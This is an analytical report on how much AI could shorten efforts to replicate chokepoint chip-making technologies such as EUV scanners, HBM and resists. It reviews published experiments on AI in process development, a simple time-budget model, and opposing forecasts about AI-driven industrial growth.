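Recording know-how also creates a risk for incumbents. As long as a skill exists only in the heads of thirty engineers, a rival has to recruit them one at a time. If the company writes that knowledge into a database for its AI agents, one person could carry it away, like the source code in the XTAL case. Suppliers that adopt AI fastest may therefore become easier to copy, unless they guard the database very well.

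Incumbents may also lose know-how if automation leads them to train fewer beginners. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside experts. In the model, automating beginners' tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth, because the best experts take on fewer beginners and their methods spread less widely. The effect on growth reverses if automation lets each expert supervise more people. The model is theoretical, and the evidence so far concerns junior employment generally, not chip-making. But if ASML or Zeiss trained fewer young engineers for this reason, their lead would depend on a shrinking number of people.

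### Hidden rules and missing data

There is a good argument that AI will make much tacit knowledge unnecessary. Know-how that people can't put into words still has physical effects that sensors can record. An experienced operator who feels that an etching chamber needs cleaning is responding to something, perhaps a slight change in pressure or in the colour of the plasma. A model trained on the chamber's sensor readings and the resulting yields could find the same signal, and might find others that no operator has noticed. AI systems already tune some machine settings in roughly this way.

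AI may be able to supply some unwritten knowledge even without data. The effect of a long wire on a fast electrical pulse is textbook physics, and a current model shown a photograph of one of the failed lasers might well have suggested moving the component. A follower with such a model in every laboratory would lose less time to faults that others already understand.

The opposing argument is that the follower lacks the data. Lee and colleagues point out that software engineers have billions of lines of public code to train AI on, while chip data is scarce, confidential and split among incompatible formats. They are writing about chip design, but production data is at least as hard to get, and a Chinese scanner maker with a dozen machines on trial has very little of it.

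Weapons designers faced a similar problem with simulation. By the 1990s their programs ran to as many as a million lines, but the designers in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* insist that the programs never replaced human judgement. According to Dennis, 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the programs rather than a particular weapon. A model that predicts how a process behaves must likewise be checked by running the process.

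Both arguments are partly right, and which one matters more depends on how quickly the follower can produce its own data. The learning curve gives a rough idea of how much AI could help. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience, a firm needs 8.6 times as much experience to halve its costs. If AI helped the firm learn more from each wafer and raised the rate to 30%, it would need only 3.8 times as much. No study has measured such a change, so the 30% is only an illustration.

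Chinese toolmakers have thousands of etching and deposition chambers running in fabs and can collect as much data from them as they like. Data on polishing EUV mirrors is much scarcer. A workshop with ten polishing lines, each taking three months per mirror, would give an AI system only 40 examples a year to learn from.

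## What AI has been shown to speed up in chip-making research

AI and faster computing have already sped up several kinds of chip-making research, in one case by up to 40 times. Most of the published gains are in computing time, engineers' time or the number of experiments, and these often don't save the calendar time needed to finish a replication programme sooner. For example, an AI system that saves an engineer ten hours a week doesn't bring the next result forward if the engineer is waiting for a wafer to come back from the fab.

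| Kind of work | What the published figures mainly measure | Where the tests took place |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers' time, computing time | On computers, like the work itself |
| Computing mask patterns | Computing time, printing errors | In simulation |
| Tuning a process step | Number and cost of experiments | Mostly in simulation, occasionally on real wafers |
| Diagnosing faults and defects | Engineers' time | In early pilots |
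| Controlling a machine | Output | In early tests at a customer |

### Chip design

Designers do nearly all their work in software, so an AI agent can change a design, run the checks and try again without waiting for a factory. Siemens (2026) says the design agents it built with Nvidia's technology verify their own work, give better results sooner and operate engineering software more reliably. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) describes a similar effort by Nvidia. TSMC is working with Nvidia to bring AI into its fabs as well as its design work, according to Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design*. These are mostly companies' accounts of their own products, and Rapidus and Cadence's hope of halving design time is still a target, not a result.

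The numbers are firmer for the simulations that designers run. Nvidia says that Infineon, a German maker of power chips, used Synopsys software on Nvidia's processors to simulate the voltage at which a chip breaks down, and that the computation ran 12 times faster (金融界, *英伟达加速工业仿真 半导体模拟最高提速40倍*, 2026).

Faster chip design does little for replication, because a rival still has to manufacture the chips. But American design software is also a chokepoint product, and AI should help a rival copy that software more than it would help them copy a lithography scanner. The rival would still need measurements from working fabs to make the software's predictions accurate.

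### Computing mask patterns

Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so corners come out rounded and neighbouring lines distort each other. Chipmakers compensate by altering the pattern on the mask, which engineers call optical proximity correction. A newer method, inverse lithography, starts from the pattern the chipmaker wants and works backwards to a mask with curved shapes, which can take trillions of calculations.

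In October 2026 Nvidia and Siemens announced that they had made such computations up to 12 times faster by combining Siemens's Calibre software with Nvidia's library for graphics processors (이, 2026, *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*). Nvidia also says that S-Litho, a lithography simulator, ran up to 40 times faster in tests by imec. Both figures are maximums, and Nvidia sells the processors. Much of the gain seems to come from running familiar physics on faster hardware, which isn't really AI.

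Neural networks can save more computing time by learning to approximate the physics. In *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization*, Guerrero (2025) trained one on about 50 samples of each type of pattern. It ran 15 times faster than an exact calculation, but on two patterns in five it misplaced edges by a nanometre or more, which is too much for the most advanced chips. Guerrero tested it only in simulation.

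Language models can also take over some of the engineers' work. A chipmaker's correction recipe may contain tens of thousands of lines of special rules, each fixing a pattern that once printed badly, and a new rule can interfere with an old one. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for the worst printing error, changes the recipe, runs a commercial correction program and records what it learned for the next attempt. The agent was tested on 20 small areas of chip layout, with ten runs of the program for each.

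| Largest printing error, average | Transistor gates | First layer of wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Language-model agent | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical search method, hardly helped because it could only adjust existing settings, while the agent could write new rules. The layouts came from an academic version of a 45-nanometre process, far behind the leading edge, and nobody printed a wafer.

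Li and colleagues work at ShanghaiTech University and Chinese companies, and their agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small Chinese model. Restrictions on the best American models would therefore do little to stop this kind of work. The agent makes a Chinese engineer better at using the correction program, for which the paper cites Siemens, but it still needs that program.

### The Lam Research experiment

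Testing an idea costs process engineers more than it costs designers. To find out what a new etching recipe does, an engineer has to run it on a wafer and examine the result under an electron microscope, which costs more than $1,000 each time. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a study from the toolmaker Lam Research, used a simulator to test whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than engineers.

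The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each player chose recipes of 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. For each recipe, the simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its depth, its width and the etching speed. All six had to fall within set limits. To imitate real costs, the game charged $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes. The player who reached the target for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success, so guessing one at a time would have cost about $67 million on average.

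Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They usually changed only one or two settings at a time and tested about four recipes per batch. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer finished for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in 21 batches of four.

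The engineers competed against three versions of Bayesian optimization. After each test, the algorithm updates a statistical model that predicts how the settings affect the result and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a recipe that the model predicts will do well, or one whose result would improve the model a lot. Each version made 100 attempts, starting from 32 random recipes, and the researchers stopped any attempt that had cost as much as the best engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less. The researchers let one of the losing attempts continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

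The algorithms did badly because they had no physics or chemistry built in. An engineer knows that some gases coat the walls of the hole and others strip the coating away, and so never considers most of the possible combinations. An algorithm without that knowledge can rule them out only through tests that cost money. Programs that mastered Go also started from nothing, but they could play millions of practice games for almost no money. The scoring put the algorithms at a further disadvantage because they tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who tested four at once paid $1,250 per recipe.

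The researchers then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. At the handover, the algorithm received all the engineer's results and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone raised the chance of a random guess succeeding to 0.27%. They tried five handover points, and even the earliest helped a great deal.

| Type of algorithm | Attempts that beat the engineer, alone | After the earliest handover |
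|---|---|---|
| Linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

All three did best with the third handover point. Earlier handovers left them with too little information, and later ones required extra tests by the engineer that cost more than they were worth. With the third handover point, the Gaussian process version reached the target for a median total of $52,000, about half of what the engineer had spent alone.

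The method may have saved much less time than money. Suppose the engineer had spent $20,000 by the handover, on four batches of four recipes. The algorithm could then have spent the remaining $32,000 testing 16 recipes one at a time. Together they would have needed 20 rounds of testing, compared with 21 for the engineer alone. A later talk by the Lam team, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the method as "dramatically faster", although the game measured only cost.

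The result is also a best case. The researchers found the best handover point by replaying the game hundreds of times, but an engineer in a laboratory has to guess it. They used a simulator partly to avoid the variation between real wafers and machines, and the simulator is, in the talk's words, "not precisely predictive". Lam still began applying the lessons to its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development*, a repost of its press release.

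The experiment is only somewhat encouraging for latecomers, because the method needs an experienced engineer to start it. However, the 2023 algorithms were at a disadvantage because they started with no knowledge of etching, and today's language models already have some.

### Tuning a process step since 2023

In 2024, Luong, Dinh and colleagues wrote in *DANA* that AI agents had not yet had "meaningful success" in industries that need reliable control of physical processes. Models have since improved a great deal, and researchers have begun to give them work that engineers normally do.

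Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested AI agents on atomic layer deposition at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The process exposes a wafer to two gases in turn, and each reacts with the surface until no free spots remain. An engineer has to find exposure times just long enough to fill the surface. Agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 searched for these times in a simulated chamber and reported success in 199 of 200 runs. They needed about 5 to 26 test growths on average, depending on the process and the starting point.

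The agents sometimes declared success too early. When GPT-5 started with exposures far too short for a slow process, it stopped at settings where the film grew at only 86% of the full rate on average. The task was also much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11. Both models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Other researchers are trying to learn more from each measurement. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers the deep silicon etching that memory makers use for the vias in HBM. Data are scarce because each measurement requires cutting through a sample and looking at the cross-section. The team, from Purdue University and Micron, used a few such measurements to adjust a simulator until it matched the real etcher. A language model suggests values for the simulator while there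 is little data, and a conventional algorithm later screens larger numbers of candidates. The method is close to Lam's, except that a language model does the engineer's part.

The adjusted simulator could then predict the depth and wall angle of etches it had not seen. But these etches differed only in opening size and number of etching cycles, and a new recipe needs fresh measurements. The method saves test wafers when a fab is adapting an existing recipe, but helps less when the fab is still looking for one.

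Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, report a larger saving on a task modelled on the Lam game. By their count, their method found a recipe in five tests, compared with 20 or more for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison favours the new method because it was first trained on an emulator, a neural network that imitates the machine, and the five tests don't include the data used to build the emulator. The recipe also passed very narrowly, etching to a depth of 2,256 nanometres when the minimum was 2,250, so a slight drift in a real chamber could make it fail.

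The best evidence from real wafers concerns a less demanding step, cutting a finished wafer into separate dies with a laser. A poor recipe chips the dies or leaves them weak, and an engineer normally needs two to four weeks to find a good one for a new product. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that searched for the recipe while a technician ran the machine. Four of the paper's seven authors work for ASMPT, which makes the machine.

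| Production wafers | Engineer | Algorithm | Algorithm, then engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the recipe | 2–4 weeks | About 3 weeks | Slightly longer |
| Wafers used in the search | 2–3 | 4 | At least 4 |
| Wafers cut per hour | 3.01 | 3.25 | 4.03 |

The algorithm saved skilled labour but no calendar time. Its recipe was 8% faster than the engineer's and produced dies about as strong, though some of its settings contradicted common engineering beliefs. An engineer then improved the recipe in one more round, making it 34% faster than the original. The opposite order worked best at Lam, so there may be no general rule about whether the engineer or the algorithm should go first.

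### Laboratories that run themselves

The laser search took 174 iterations over three weeks, or about eight a day. The computing was probably quick, and most of the time presumably went on cutting wafers, inspecting them and breaking dies to test their strength. A self-driving laboratory would automate those jobs too. An AI system would choose each experiment, and machines would run it, measure the result and send it back to the AI.

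Such a laboratory could finish sooner by working nights and weekends. If the technician worked 40 hours a week and the machines could run for all 168, the same experiments would take five days instead of three weeks. Leeftink and colleagues think that data from similar materials could also reduce the search from weeks to days. Yanguas-Gil's agent is compatible with a real deposition tool at Argonne that was designed to work with generative AI, but the published tests used only the simulated one.

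Running experiments around the clock works well for a single step whose result is visible within hours. Fabs already run day and night, so a change whose effect shows only in the finished chip would still take months to test.

### Diagnosing faults and controlling machines

When a chip fails, the cause may have occurred at any step in the fab. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a batch of 25 wafers went through 200 to 500 steps in older processes. At 16 nanometres and below, it can go through 1,000 to 2,000, and a full record of the batch can reach 300 to 800 gigabytes. No engineer can read all of that, so software that narrows the search is valuable.

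AI can also save some calendar time by speeding up diagnosis, because engineers have to find the cause of a fault before they can test a remedy. If a fab takes four months to run a batch and one month to diagnose a fault, using AI to cut the diagnosis to a week would shorten each round from five months to a little over four.

ASML is applying AI to its own machines with Mistral, a French AI company. ASML (2026) says that in early pilots, AI identified certain faults more than 70% faster and as accurately as ASML's engineers. It also says that AI speeds up its electron-beam inspection machines without reducing their accuracy. The two companies are also working on better mask-correction recipes, and in January 2026 ASML completed an early customer trial of its first generative AI product.

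Faster diagnosis would help an unreliable machine most. If a scanner is out of action 5% of the time and a third of that time is spent finding the fault, cutting the search time by 70% raises its working time from 95% to about 96%. On the same assumptions, a prototype that is out of action half the time would go from 50% to about 62%. But ASML's system draws on error logs and service records from many machines, and the team in Shenzhen has only one prototype.

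ASML also uses AI to choose the settings of its EUV light source, which otherwise takes much trial and error. The company says these settings increased the power that reaches the wafer in early tests at a customer, but it does not say by how much. Of these applications, this one comes closest to the parts that hold China back, but it only improves a working light source, which a latecomer would first have to build.

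### Why faster mask computation doesn't bring a light source closer

The largest published speed-ups are in lithography computation, but they do very little to help a state build an EUV machine. The Rayleigh criterion relates the smallest printable feature to the light's wavelength and a process factor, k₁. A better mask can only lower k₁, while a new light source changes the wavelength. On an immersion scanner, lowering k₁ from 0.30 to 0.28 shrinks the smallest feature from 43 to 40 nanometres. For closely packed lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ can't fall below 0.25, so features can't be smaller than about 36 nanometres however much computing power a chipmaker has. A standard EUV machine prints 16-nanometre features even at an undemanding k₁ of 0.4.

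The time saved is modest as well. If computing a set of masks takes two weeks, a 12-fold speed-up saves about 13 days, but the wafers may then spend six months in the fab. The mask software is also useful only with a working scanner, and it doesn't help engineers make a laser more powerful, keep tin off a collector or polish a mirror.

Better masks help a chipmaker that has no EUV machine get more out of its immersion scanners. China may therefore benefit more from this work in its multipatterning than in its EUV programme.

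Simulations of the light source itself would be more relevant to EUV, but engineers would still have to run the chosen design for months to see whether it lasted. China seems to have most of this long-term testing still to do on its sources.

It is harder to establish whether AI has shortened the development of any chokepoint tool. ASML says AI speeds up its design cycles and that its engineers have used it to explore more than 12,000 designs, but doesn't say how much sooner any machine or part was ready. Similarly, the cut in Substrate's computing costs doesn't show how much earlier its X-ray machine will work.

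ASML has used AI in some of its products for more than a decade, yet its High NA machines have fallen about two years behind schedule. The delay might have been longer without AI, and most of that AI was much weaker than today's. But if AI had already made scanner development several times faster, the effect should be visible in ASML's schedule by now.

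## How far advanced AI could shorten a replication programme

AI systems are improving so quickly that tests from 2023 or 2025 are a poor guide to what AI will do for a programme that runs into the 2030s. But even a perfect AI engineer would have to wait for wafers to come out of the fab. The time saved therefore depends on how much of the programme is work that AI can speed up.

### Thinking, experiments and waiting

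A simple model divides the time into three parts:

total time = thinking + (rounds of experiment × length of a round) + fixed waits

Thinking includes design, calculation and working out why something failed. It counts only when the rest of the programme is waiting for it, so the time an engineer spends studying old results while new wafers are in the fab is excluded. In a round of experiment, the team makes something, tests it and uses the result to decide what to make next. Fixed waits are delays that no insight can remove, such as the months it takes to put up a building or to find out whether a laser lasts.

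A hypothetical ten-year programme consists of four years of thinking, four years of experiments (eight six-month rounds) and two years of fixed waits.

| What AI changes | Thinking | Experiments | Waits | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.04 | 4 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Thinking is 10 times faster, with half as many rounds | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
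| Thinking takes no time and the first attempt works | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Speeding up the thinking tenfold makes the whole programme only 1.6 times faster, and speeding it up 100-fold saves just four more months. A state with the world's best AI would therefore finish only slightly sooner than a rival with very good AI, unless the better AI also needed fewer experiments. The programme would still take at least two years because of the fixed waits.

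These results depend heavily on the split between the three parts. The next table compares the same programme with two others that also take ten years.

| Programme | Thinking, experiments, waits | Thinking 10 times faster | Also half as many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly software | 7, 2, 1 | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| The example above | 4, 4, 2 | 6.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Mostly laboratory work | 1, 6, 3 | 9.1 years | 6.1 years |

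Chip design software probably belongs near the top of this table. EUV lithography seems closer to the bottom, since its pioneers spent most of their time getting a machine to work after the basic physics was settled. Nobody has published such a split for a real replication programme.

Halving the number of rounds is also harder than it sounds. In Lam Research's etching game, the best combination of engineer and algorithm halved the cost but probably needed almost as many rounds of testing. AI could instead shorten each round by diagnosing faults faster. If it cut each of the eight rounds from six months to five, the programme would finish eight months sooner.

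### Parallel work, money and robots

Running experiments side by side reduces the number of rounds when a team already knows its options. Suppose four repairs for a fault look equally promising and only one works. Trying them one at a time takes two and a half rounds on average, while trying them all together takes one. If each round takes six months, trying them together saves nine months on average. Extra machines don't help when each result determines what to test next. Engineers can't learn how tin damages a new mirror coating, for example, until they have a light source that runs long enough to damage it.

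Testing many units in parallel can replace only some long endurance tests. Twelve lasers running for a month give as many hours of operation as one laser running for a year. This will reveal faults that occur at random, but not a part that wears out after eight months, because no laser runs that long.

A state can also pay several teams to attempt the whole programme and use whichever result comes first. Suppose one team could take anything from 6 to 14 years, with every length equally likely, for an average of ten. The fastest of four such teams would need 7.6 years on average (6 + 8/5), and the fastest of nine would need 6.8 (6 + 8/10). Human lithography engineers are too scarce to staff nine teams, but a state can run as many copies of an AI engineer as it has computers for. The real gain would be smaller because the teams would share some obstacles. Nine Chinese teams, for example, would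 all lack EUV mirrors.

A programme with enough money can lower the floor somewhat by starting things before it is sure it needs them. If one of the two years of fixed waits is for building a fab, and the state builds it while the experiments continue, the 4.4 years fall to 3.4. The risk is that the building won't suit the machine. A fab designed for scanners the size of a bus would have no room for one as large as the Shenzhen prototype.

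Money can also shorten each round. Wafers in a busy commercial fab spend much of their time queueing for machines, so a state that paid to keep a fab half empty for research would get its test wafers back sooner.

Robots would help most with work that people now do by hand and only during working hours, such as preparing samples, assembling machines and putting up buildings. They would help much less with processing wafers in a fab, where machines already do nearly all the handling, day and night.

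### A Samsung engineer's sceptical estimate

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States estimates that chip-making capacity would grow only 20% to 30% faster over the next two to three years if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived tomorrow. The estimate comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong that defines AGI as AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed.

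The 20% to 30% increase applies to the growth rate, not to the number of chips. The engineer starts from a forecast that capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below will grow by 14% a year, and raises this to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, the world's advanced capacity would be 8% to 11% higher than without AGI. If the higher rates continued, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

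The engineer's post allows for AI doing the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster, which would almost eliminate the thinking part of the model. Experiments and waits would remain, and the engineer gives several reasons why these would hardly shrink.

A wafer takes months to go from bare silicon to finished chips, and leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of such runs to raise the yield of a new process. AI could analyse each run much faster, but the fab would still have to do the runs.

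Simulation can't yet replace physical test runs, because the steps in a process affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands. A change in step 50 may cause a defect in step 350. A process with 500 steps has about 125,000 pairs of steps that could interact. Most pairs presumably don't, but engineers often find out which ones do only when something fails. The sensors in a fab may also fail to record the cause of a defect, in which case AI can't find it in the data.

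Some failures appear only in volume production. If a fault affects one wafer in a thousand, a batch of 25 test wafers has a 2.5% chance of revealing it, while in a fab that processes 1,000 wafers a day it will occur about once a day.

According to the post, an EUV machine arrives 12 to 18 months after the customer orders it. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab. ASML's suppliers would all have to expand too, and grinding optics takes time. Building a fab takes from 18 months in Taiwan to 38 in the United States, and the engineer thinks better planning by AI would save three to six months of that. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults show.

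The engineer doesn't think humanoid robots would change the result much. Fabs are already automated except for maintenance and repair, and a robot that confused two similar seals could do enormous damage, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Human technicians can learn the work in eight weeks to two years. This argument is convincing for running fabs, but the engineer attributes many of the worst delays to building fabs and assembling lithography machines, and hardly considers what robots could do there.

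### How much weight the estimate deserves

The engineer calls the figure of 20% to 30% "ultimately a guess" and doesn't derive it from the individual delays. The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in the analysis of existing bottlenecks, but much less confident about what AGI could do. The engineer relied heavily on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for research and writing, and the page has a notice at the top about LessWrong's rule against such work. The engineer's reasons deserve more weight than the number, because they come from someone who works on yield and they fit the evidence from ASML's history and from the tests of AI in process research.

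The post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is right. In July 2026, ASML put its capacity for the whole year at around 65 standard EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says the company shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. The correction slightly strengthens the engineer's argument, because ASML is a tighter bottleneck than the quarterly figure implies.

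A bigger problem is that ordinary investment may already be doing more than the engineer expected of AGI. ASML plans to add 30% to its EUV capacity in 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines a year. It has the same plans for its immersion machines. Hsiao reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) that neither increase would need new cleanrooms. By October ASML expected that even this would not meet demand and was looking for ways to expand further, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Growth of 30% a year at the main bottleneck makes a baseline of 14% look low, although ASML's yearly output isn't the same as the world's chip-making capacity.

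The estimate also concerns companies that already know how to make the product and want to make more of it. A company replicating the product has more to learn, so AI should be able to save it a larger share of its time. But it faces all the same waits as an incumbent, usually with worse equipment and less data. The estimate is therefore more useful for volume production, the last stage of replication, than for earlier stages.

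### The case for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to transform physical production far more than this. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a process in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that output keeps doubling. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that can build copies of themselves, and finally makes things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

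AI-directed labour matters most for a replication programme that starts soon, because the programme wouldn't have to wait for robots. A technician with a camera and an earpiece could service a machine, guided by an AI system with a record of every fault the machine has had. This would ease the shortage of experienced staff, at least for tasks that a person can do from instructions.

The gain from using AI to bring every worker up to the level of the best depends on how much better the best are than the average. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, a Forethought essay on LessWrong, raised David Manheim's objection that the essay seems to assume productivity follows a bell curve. Bringing everyone up to the top level adds 50% to output if the best workers are 1.5 times as productive as the average, but multiplies it by ten if a few are ten times as productive. Making EUV mirrors may well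 be work in which a few people are far more productive than the rest. But the AI has to learn the best workers' methods from someone, and a country replicating Zeiss's mirrors has none of the best mirror makers.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that would pay for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour.

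Binder then calculates how fast the US economy could grow if it reinvested its output in its own expansion. The calculation uses the government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Today, a country that doubled its factories wouldn't have the workers to staff them, but this limit disappears if factories can also make the workers. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This assumes American production methods from 2017 and no new inventions.

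Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would hardly slow the growth of an automated economy, because they make up a small part of its total costs. This would weaken the leverage of chokepoint suppliers, since a state with such an economy could afford to make its chips on slow, wasteful machines.

However, the calculation is of little use for working out how to build a machine that a country can't yet build. It assumes that every industry already has the know-how it needs, and with only 402 industries, the tables can't show that a whole class of machines depends on one German mirror maker. Binder considers the possibility that AI can't do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This works for tasks that most people can learn. But in a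 chokepoint industry, the missing task may be one that nobody in the country knows how to do, and moving a million people from other jobs wouldn't change that.

In Binder's scenario, robots start from almost nothing, the machine tools needed to make them are scarce, and overall production takes several years to double. Electricity supply doubles in about four years and again in the next two. A five-year replication programme that began when AGI arrived would therefore be well advanced before robots became plentiful, and it might have to compete with robot makers for machine tools.

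An Effective Altruism Forum member who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation gives the maximum growth rate for an economy that reinvests everything, while real states would also spend on consumption and argue about regulation. Binder says an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months.

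### Where the two sides disagree

The sceptical and optimistic forecasts are similar for the first few years. If the engineer's higher growth rates continued, advanced chip capacity would double in a little over four years, and Binder expects electricity supply to double in about the same time. The forecasts diverge after that because Binder expects each doubling to come faster than the last, while the engineer doesn't look that far ahead. Someone planning a three-year programme could accept both forecasts, but plans for a programme of ten years or more depend heavily on which is right.

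The engineer lists five developments that would justify a change of mind:

- AI predicts yield accurately without physical wafer runs.
- AI helps ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, despite the limits of its suppliers.
- AI finds a way to make concrete reach full strength in hours.
- AI discovers a form of lithography that avoids EUV altogether and that factories can build quickly in large numbers.
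- History provides examples of automation that removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical system.

Accurate yield prediction would matter most for replication, because it would reduce the number of rounds. If simulation cut the eight rounds in the invented programme to two, the total would fall to 3.4 years. There is little sign yet that simulation can do this, since the simulators used in process research still depend on measurements from real wafers.

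ASML's output is the easiest of the five to follow. Reaching 200 machines in two years would take growth of about 75% a year, and ASML currently plans for 30%. But growth that fast would be weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because the cause might instead be customers paying for new factories.

New lithography methods already exist, but Canon's nanoimprint machine has sold slowly and Substrate's X-ray machine isn't in production. Concrete that hardens faster would shorten a wait that seems fixed, but it would save a replication programme only a few weeks per building.

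Binder gives no comparable list, and says that objections to explosive growth "miss the point" unless they address the production data. Binder accepts that a few tasks may be hard to automate, that companies may take years to adopt AGI, and that governments may restrict it, but expects each to delay the explosion rather than prevent it. The argument also depends on AGI, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to it. Evidence that robots remained unreliable long after AI had mastered office work would therefore weaken the argument more than any economic statistic.

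Both sides could be right about their own subject. Robots might multiply factories of a known kind very quickly while engineers still need years of trial and error to get a new kind of machine working. One commenter on Forethought's podcast similarly wrote that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tools and supply chains rather than design.

### EUV, immersion scanners, HBM and chemicals

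The model works differently for each of the technologies that China is trying to replicate.

| Technology | Stage China has reached | Slowest remaining step | What AI can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Complete prototype, no known working chip | Making the mirrors, then proving that the light source lasts | Laser and optical design, planning of polishing, fault diagnosis |
| Immersion scanners | Factory tests on simpler chips | A domestic source of lenses, then overlay good enough for 7 nanometres | Correction of repeated alignment errors, fault diagnosis |
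| HBM3E | Limited production, with yield estimates of 25% to 40% | Raising front-end yield and adding capacity | Causes of bad dies, settings for etching and bonding |
| ArF resists | At least one product past qualification, under 1% of the home market | Qualification for each layer, and fabs' reluctance to switch | Search for recipes, control of each batch |
| EUV resists | Research | Access to an EUV scanner for testing | Search for recipes |

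In EUV lithography, experiments on the mirrors probably take the most time. Suppose a Chinese workshop needs nine months to polish, coat and measure a mirror, and gets it right on the sixth attempt, after four and a half years. An AI system would save none of this time by designing the optics in a day, but it would save more than two years if it learned enough from each attempt to succeed on the third. Learning that quickly would be hard because the attempts produce so little data, although AI could also learn from data on polishing simpler mirrors.

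Building an immersion scanner involves several chains of work that run in parallel, so the model, which treats a programme as a single chain, fits it poorly. The slowest chain determines when the scanner is ready. If the wafer stage will take two years and the lenses six, AI that finishes the stage in one year doesn't bring the scanner any closer. AI could probably shorten the two to three years of factory tests that Korean experts expect, since it can search for the cause of each fault and correct errors that recur in the same way on every wafer, but it can't correct a lens that scatters light. AI Futures Project's range of 2032 to 2038 for 7-nanometre production on Chinese scanners would therefore shift mainly if AI helped a Chinese company learn to make lenses.

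AI could help soonest with HBM. CXMT already processes thousands of wafers a month, so it has plenty of data on which dies fail and where. SK Hynix and Samsung reportedly needed two years to raise their HBM3E yields, enough time for fewer than five complete rounds of five months each. CXMT can learn faster by testing dies before it stacks them, and AI could help it learn more from each test. Higher yields would raise output without new machines. But CXMT also needs more capacity, which depends on buildings and equipment, and the Samsung engineer's objections apply in full to that expansion.

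If finding a resist recipe takes two years and qualifying it takes one, a tenfold faster search cuts the total from three years to 1.2, of which one year is qualification. The model also leaves out customer demand. Nata's resist qualified but customers didn't want it, so a Japanese export ban would have helped Nata more than better AI.

No source gives a reliable range for how many years AI would take off any of these programmes. AI will probably cut a larger share of the remaining time for HBM than for EUV, but the EUV programme has longer to run. If China would otherwise need nine or ten years to reach volume production of EUV machines, cutting that by a fifth would save about two years. Halving the time it still needs to replace foreign HBM would save roughly the same amount.

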